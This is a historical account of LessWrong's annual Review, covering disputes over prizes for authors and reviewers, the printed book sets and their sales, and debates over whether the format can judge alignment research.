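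Kosoy thought this was a poor way to divide up the work, because it separates an AI's motives from its competence and treats motives as the urgent part. Real systems are brilliant at some things and poor at others. A well-meaning AI could be superhuman at planning but bad at understanding its user, and its honest mistakes could then be elaborate and catastrophic. The division would be reasonable if competence came in a single amount, since a weak well-meaning AI would make silly mistakes and a strong one would make few. She preferred to define what it means for an AI to be safe, and then work out how to build one that fits the definition. Shah disagreed with her here too, and in a late review of his own he still supported Christiano's definition and wanted the post included.

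### Complaints about the awards

One reader of the announcement thought it "a bit silly" to let Yudkowsky compete on a site he had founded, a little like entering a song contest against Taylor Swift on a Taylor Swift fan site. The reader allowed that the competition might encourage Yudkowsky to write more. Someone replied that it did feel odd, but that Yudkowsky hadn't come first and the Review was supposed to find the best writing, whoever had done it. The comparison in another reply was to Taylor Swift founding a community to write the best songs in the world because an alien god had demanded to hear them and everyone's fate depended on the result. She would be hard to beat, but the contestants would really be competing against the god's standards.

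That is a good reason to let people vote for Yudkowsky's posts, which came second and third, but a weaker reason to make him eligible for prize money. The team already let people vote for posts by its own staff, who could not win prizes. Pace's post, for example, came fifth and was ineligible. The team could have treated Yudkowsky, the founder, the same way without changing the ranking.

Someone also complained that the list gave too little credit to some people who had written many reviews. The team member who compiled it admitted this and apologised. There had been many reviews and little time, so the list linked mostly to people with a couple of high-profile reviews, who were easier to track down than those who had written more. The complaint resembled the problem that had led Arnold to start the Review, which was that valuable work tends to go unrewarded when it attracts little attention.

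## Did the prizes and the books achieve their purpose?

The LessWrong team offered the reviewers' prize to get people to criticise old posts. The estimates of $33 and then $22 an hour were averages, and the actual awards varied much more than those figures suggest. The smallest prize for a review was $100 and the fund was at most $2,000, so at least 19 of the 39 reviewers won nothing for their reviews. Kosoy's $300 for three reviews works out to more than $33 an hour if she spent less than nine hours on them. Nobody knew beforehand whether they would win.

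The commenter who first estimated the hourly pay, under *Please Critique Things for the Review!*, doubted that many people would review for pleasure either. People write posts without pay, the commenter argued, but few academics call refereeing a highlight of their job. The commenter also asked, borrowing an old economists' joke, why people weren't already reviewing if it was so valuable. Ruby, however, thought the turnout was surprisingly good and would not have been puzzled if it had been a fifth as large.

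Bendini, who had complained of a shortage of reviews, thought it odd that people kept writing new posts unasked but neglected reviewing, which was easier and offered $2,000 in prizes. Ruby counted 199 new posts between 8 December and 3 January, but users with over 1,000 karma had written only 95 of them, and about four in five reviewers came from that group. The count of reviews covered an extra week, so Ruby suggested raising the 95 posts to about 120 and comparing that with the 82 reviews, which gives roughly two reviews for every three posts.

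Reviewing may not have been the easier job. Bendini pointed out that a typical LessWrong essay states one or two big ideas and spends the rest explaining them. It offers little evidence to check, so a critic has to accept the theory or challenge all of it. Arnold agreed, and thought that doing this properly could take more than a month. He suggested that reviewers instead list the questions they would need answered before they could judge a post. His example was a question from Eli Tyre about whether there had really been a "memetic collapse", a decline in the quality of widely shared ideas, as Yudkowsky had claimed. In February Arnold was still hoping that someone would investigate, and admitted that the site had not offered good enough rewards for it. Reviewers had only a chance at $300, which was too little to pay for that kind of research.

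Recognition may have been a better incentive. Arnold told reviewers that writing a review might be an easier way to get into the book than writing a post, and one reviewer reported earning more karma from reviews than from most comments. There is also slight evidence that the Review affected authors. In the thread *What is the plan for incorporation of comments into the book?*, one user was revisiting unfinished ideas for posts because anything published by the end of December 2019 would be eligible for the next Review rather than the one after.

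None of this could have won over the user who objected on principle. When asked how the team might change the Review to meet his concerns, he said he didn't think it was useful at all. A commenter who doubted that citations were a good enough guide gave the example of "Eternity in Six Hours", a paper about how fast a civilisation could spread between galaxies. Many people cite the argument it supports, but as far as the commenter knew, few had spent much time checking the paper. The commenter had started an audit but not finished it, which gives some support to both the case for reviewing and the complaint that it is hard work.

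### The books

The team began selling the printed collection, *A Map that Reflects the Territory*, in December 2020. It is a set of five books, each four inches by six, because test readers were most likely to finish books of that size. Pace edited it with Jacob Lagerros of the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, and with help from the rest of the team. *The LessWrong 2018 Book is Available for Pre-order* (2020) lists 44 pieces: ten each in Epistemology, Coordination and Alignment, nine in Curiosity and five in Agency. The books also reprint some reviews and comment threads, and the editors redrew more than 40 graphs.

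The editors mostly followed the vote. They included all of the top sixteen posts and 41 of the top 44. Pace said they cut the other three mainly for space. One was the 2018 review of alignment research and charities, which was nearly long enough to fill another volume and would date quickly. Another was Katja Grace's "Will AI See Sudden Progress?", because more than half of its ideas overlapped with Christiano's higher-ranked post on the same subject. The third was Scott Alexander's "A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy". The remaining pieces in the books are extras the editors added for context.

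The Alignment volume opens with AI progress and its risks, for readers new to the subject, then covers open research problems. It includes "Embedded Agents", "The Rocket Alignment Problem" and Shah's post on coherence arguments. It also has a small debate about iterated amplification, Christiano's plan for training AI in steps. In each step, a person answers hard questions with the help of many copies of the current AI, and the next AI learns to give those answers on its own. An FAQ by Alex Zhu explains the plan, and two pieces by Yudkowsky criticise it. Pace warned that newcomers would find this volume tough. Two more alignment posts, including the one on minimal circuits, are in the Curiosity volume.

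Kosoy won her prize for reviewing three posts. Shah's made it into the set, but "Realism about rationality" and "Clarifying 'AI Alignment'" did not. The awards fit Pace's version of the terms better than Arnold's original one, which covered only reviews printed in the book and would have been an awkward basis for rewarding her reviews of the two missing posts.

The set of books sold for $29 including postage. The team had ordered 1,000 sets and sold 270 on the first day. After 700 sales they doubled the order, and sales soon passed 1,000. A thousand sets would bring in $29,000, about seven times the prize fund, but the team still described the print run as loss-making and thought a profit was unlikely. The books therefore probably cost the team several times as much as the prizes did.

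In January 2020, a reader asked whether the prizes and the books were worth it, and what failure would have looked like. Nobody answered the second question. On the first, a team member replied that it was "not obvious" that even the Review itself had been worth its very high costs, though it quite possibly had, and that many of the benefits would come slowly and be hard to measure.

The team's best argument for print was about the incentives of people writing online. One member said that the finality of a physical book gives the Review real stakes. On the launch site Product Hunt, Lagerros wrote that the team wanted to reward careful, nuanced writing that lasts, and to give people something to read away from a screen. At least one buyer agreed that it helped to read away from a screen, since he had found that he read the website mostly to procrastinate.

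The books were also meant for people who didn't follow the site, but there is little evidence that they reached them. The team dropped the working title "The LessWrong Review 2018" because it made people they asked think that the contents would be out of date or that the series had to be read in order. Several users thought leaving the year off the front cover was misleading, since buyers might expect the best that LessWrong had ever published on a subject. Pace offered free copies to bloggers, including critics of the site, and promised to link to their reviews however hostile they were. LessWrong's own index lists two reviews of the Epistemology volume, both by LessWrong users. Early sales were quick and beat the team's expectations, but the buyers could easily have been people who already liked the site.

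### The team's verdict

Arnold published his assessment of the Review in February 2020, before the book existed or any prizes had been awarded. He thought the Review had been worth doing and that they should do it again. As an author, he had found it rewarding to learn that his posts had affected people over the long term, and he guessed that others felt the same.

The results Arnold knew of were modest. At least four people had updated their posts because of the Review, but two of them, including Arnold himself, were on the team. About 40 authors had posts in the running. He didn't think the reviews had settled any disagreements, though the votes gave a clearer idea of how controversial each post was. The Review did produce a different list from karma, since "Arbital Postmortem", the 2018 post with the highest karma, was not on it. That doesn't necessarily make the Review's list better,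 and a change to the karma system partway through the year made the two harder to compare.

He acknowledged that a small number of people had done most of the reviewing, and that 75 posts were more than anyone could easily think about at once. He considered giving each user ten random posts to assess the next time. A couple of people had told him that reviewing felt like work, and he thought the strength of internet forums was that they make intellectual work feel like play. If he was right, larger prizes would have helped only so much, because paying people tends to remind them that they are working.

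Arnold expected most of the value to come from better long-term incentives, which he also thought were the hardest thing to assess. He bet that by 2030, after ten years of such reviews, LessWrong would be demonstrably better at reasoning.

### Larger prizes, then none

The second round kept the same prize terms, but *The LessWrong 2019 Review* (2020) opened nominations and voting to anyone who had registered before 2019. The prizes then grew for a while before the team stopped announcing them:

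| Year of posts | Prizes for authors | Prizes for reviewers | Book set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2,000 | Up to $2,000 | *A Map that Reflects the Territory* |
| 2019 | $2,000 | Up to $2,000 | *The Engines of Cognition* |
| 2020 | $13,540 | $3,600 | *The Carving of Reality* |
| 2021 | $100 to $800 a post | Yes | None |
| 2022 | None announced | $1,750 in the first batch | None |
| 2023 | None announced | None announced | None |
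| 2024 | None announced | None announced | None |

In the round for 2019 posts, Arnold deliberately paid more for reviews than for posts that took the same effort. He made a particular effort to reward people who had checked facts, but could find only two or three. One post reviewers might have checked was Scott Alexander's review of *The Secret of Our Success*, a book about how much people owe to inherited culture. A user called Fiddler argued that Alexander had mostly quoted cherry-picked anecdotes without saying which he believed, and that some of them were wrong. The post still came fourth, though nobody rebutted this criticism.

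Arnold asked around, and a few people he respected said they agreed with some of the criticism but had voted for the post because it gave them an important way of looking at the world. That is a defensible way to vote, but it means a reviewer can find real faults in a post, get no reply and make little difference to the ranking, which limits what any prize for reviewers can achieve.

The 2020 posts attracted the most money. Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong, provided $10,000 for authors and matched $1,770 in donations from users. The top authors received $1,000 each. Twenty-two reviewers shared $3,600, with $600 for the most successful. Arnold had wondered in 2020 whether reviewers should get the larger share of the prizes, but the reviewers' share fell from a half to about a fifth. He did try his other idea, paying people directly, by hiring a user called Bucky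 to write some in-depth reviews.

By February 2023 he was less sure about the prize money. He gave $800 to each of the top two posts from 2021 and smaller amounts to many others. He said that before the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruism, he would have wanted much larger prizes. But many winners already had full-time jobs that gave them time to write, so he couldn't tell how rewarding a prize was to them. Critics of the AI Alignment Prize had made a similar complaint, that it paid people for research they would have done anyway.

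The following winter's awards, posted under *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (2023), went to reviewers while reviewing was still under way, so they could encourage more reviews. The first batch had 19 awards of $50 to $200. Ten went to authors reviewing their own posts, who know best how their views have changed but are not the critics Arnold was asking for in January 2020.

Since then, the rewards have mostly been attention. LessWrong gives winning posts their own artwork and ranks reviewers on a leaderboard. If a review has at least 10 karma, the site also shows a line of it wherever it features the post, so *Deeper Reviews for the Top 15 of the 2024 Review* (2026) advises reviewers to polish the opening. People who skim the list of winners will therefore see a critic's objection even if it doesn't change the vote, which wasn't so in the Fiddler case.

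People kept writing reviews after the cash prizes ended. The first round had 39 reviewers, while *Voting Results for the 2023 Review* (2025) reports 100 for posts from 2023. Posts from 2024 had 94. This doesn't prove that the early prizes were useless, because the site had grown and the rules had changed. A post now needs at least one review to reach the final vote, so people who like a post have a reason to review it.

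A commenter on *Are we full of bullshit?* (2025), the launch post for the latest completed round, pointed out that under that rule, the first person to criticise an unreviewed post helps it into the final vote. A critic who wants to keep the post out does better to say nothing, or to wait until someone who likes it has reviewed it. The commenter suggested labelling such reviews as critical and not counting them towards the requirement.

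RobertM, who wrote the launch post, called himself one of the more sceptical members of the team. He said they argue every year about whether the Review is a good use of time and always decide that it is. He defended it by saying that LessWrong users mostly discuss questions they can't settle by experiment, so they need some way to find out whether ideas that once excited them still make sense. One reader thought the Review was badly designed for this because it selects the best posts, not popular ones that turned out to be wrong. The reply was that anyone who wants a list of those can compare high-karma posts with the Review's results.

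In *Voting Results for the 2024 Review* (2026), RobertM reported that 363 people voted, up from 59 in the first round, but only 135 of them cast six or more votes. He also praised Zack M. Davis, the reviewer other users disagreed with most, for influencing his vote, which he said few reviews had done.

### Can this format judge alignment research?

Arnold admitted that he, like other readers, had trouble with the technical posts. In 2023 he gave an honourable mention to a post on infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty that Kosoy helped develop, though he said he didn't really understand it. The post had fallen below his cutoff, but he got a sense that it would one day be important whenever someone tried to explain it to him, which is a shaky basis for a research prize.

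After the first round he had considered a separate review for alignment, perhaps covering work published outside the Alignment Forum. Shah objected, comparing the plan to having biologists decide which physics papers to publish. He thought the field had two broad camps, one close to MIRI and the other containing nearly everyone else, and that the Forum mostly represented the first. Shah was then at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, where he counted only himself and Filan as part of the Forum. He counted only Christiano at OpenAI and only Ngo at DeepMind.

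Arnold thought it would be more like a few biologists starting an odd physics journal, which physicists could ignore. Shah replied that no public system existed for evaluating safety work from those organisations, so newcomers would take the first one seriously whether or not it deserved that. Another commenter found this strange, since newcomers can misunderstand anything said in public and Shah could answer bad ideas with counterarguments. Shah said he sometimes did, but that it took a long time and people rarely left the first worldview they adopted.

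The argument resumed in January 2023, when a member of the team asked alignment researchers to try the existing Review on the 88 alignment posts nominated that year. The request named Shah and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, among the people who had wanted more review in the field. Shah didn't remember it that way. He wanted someone to go through the details and say whether the evidence was stronger or weaker than it looked, but he expected reviewers to repeat familiar arguments about whether a line of research was worth pursuing at all. He doubted that typical commenters knew enough machine learning to review a technical paper in that detail. He added that reviewers would need to be better thinkers than the authors to fix the field's confused work. Shlegeris agreed with him.

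Someone pointed out that reviewers don't have to make fewer mistakes than authors, only different ones. Shah accepted that he had overstated his case, but still didn't expect reviewers to catch much. Arnold found this attitude "self-defeatingly wrong", because Shah and Shlegeris presumably thought they could do better than the writers who frustrated them. Shah answered that he did give detailed feedback, mostly in private and on papers. He said that making it public would take perhaps ten times as much work, since he would have to write for strangers with very different backgrounds and hold himself to a higher standard.

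Prizes of a few hundred dollars don't come close to covering the cost of the kind of reviewing Shah wanted. One researcher in the discussion was considering a properly funded alignment journal that would pay expert reviewers and aim to return first reviews within two weeks. Another participant suggested that detailed checks are more useful soon after publication, while a review two years later is better for judging how much the work mattered. On that view, even a much larger LessWrong prize would come too late for the reviewing Shah wanted.
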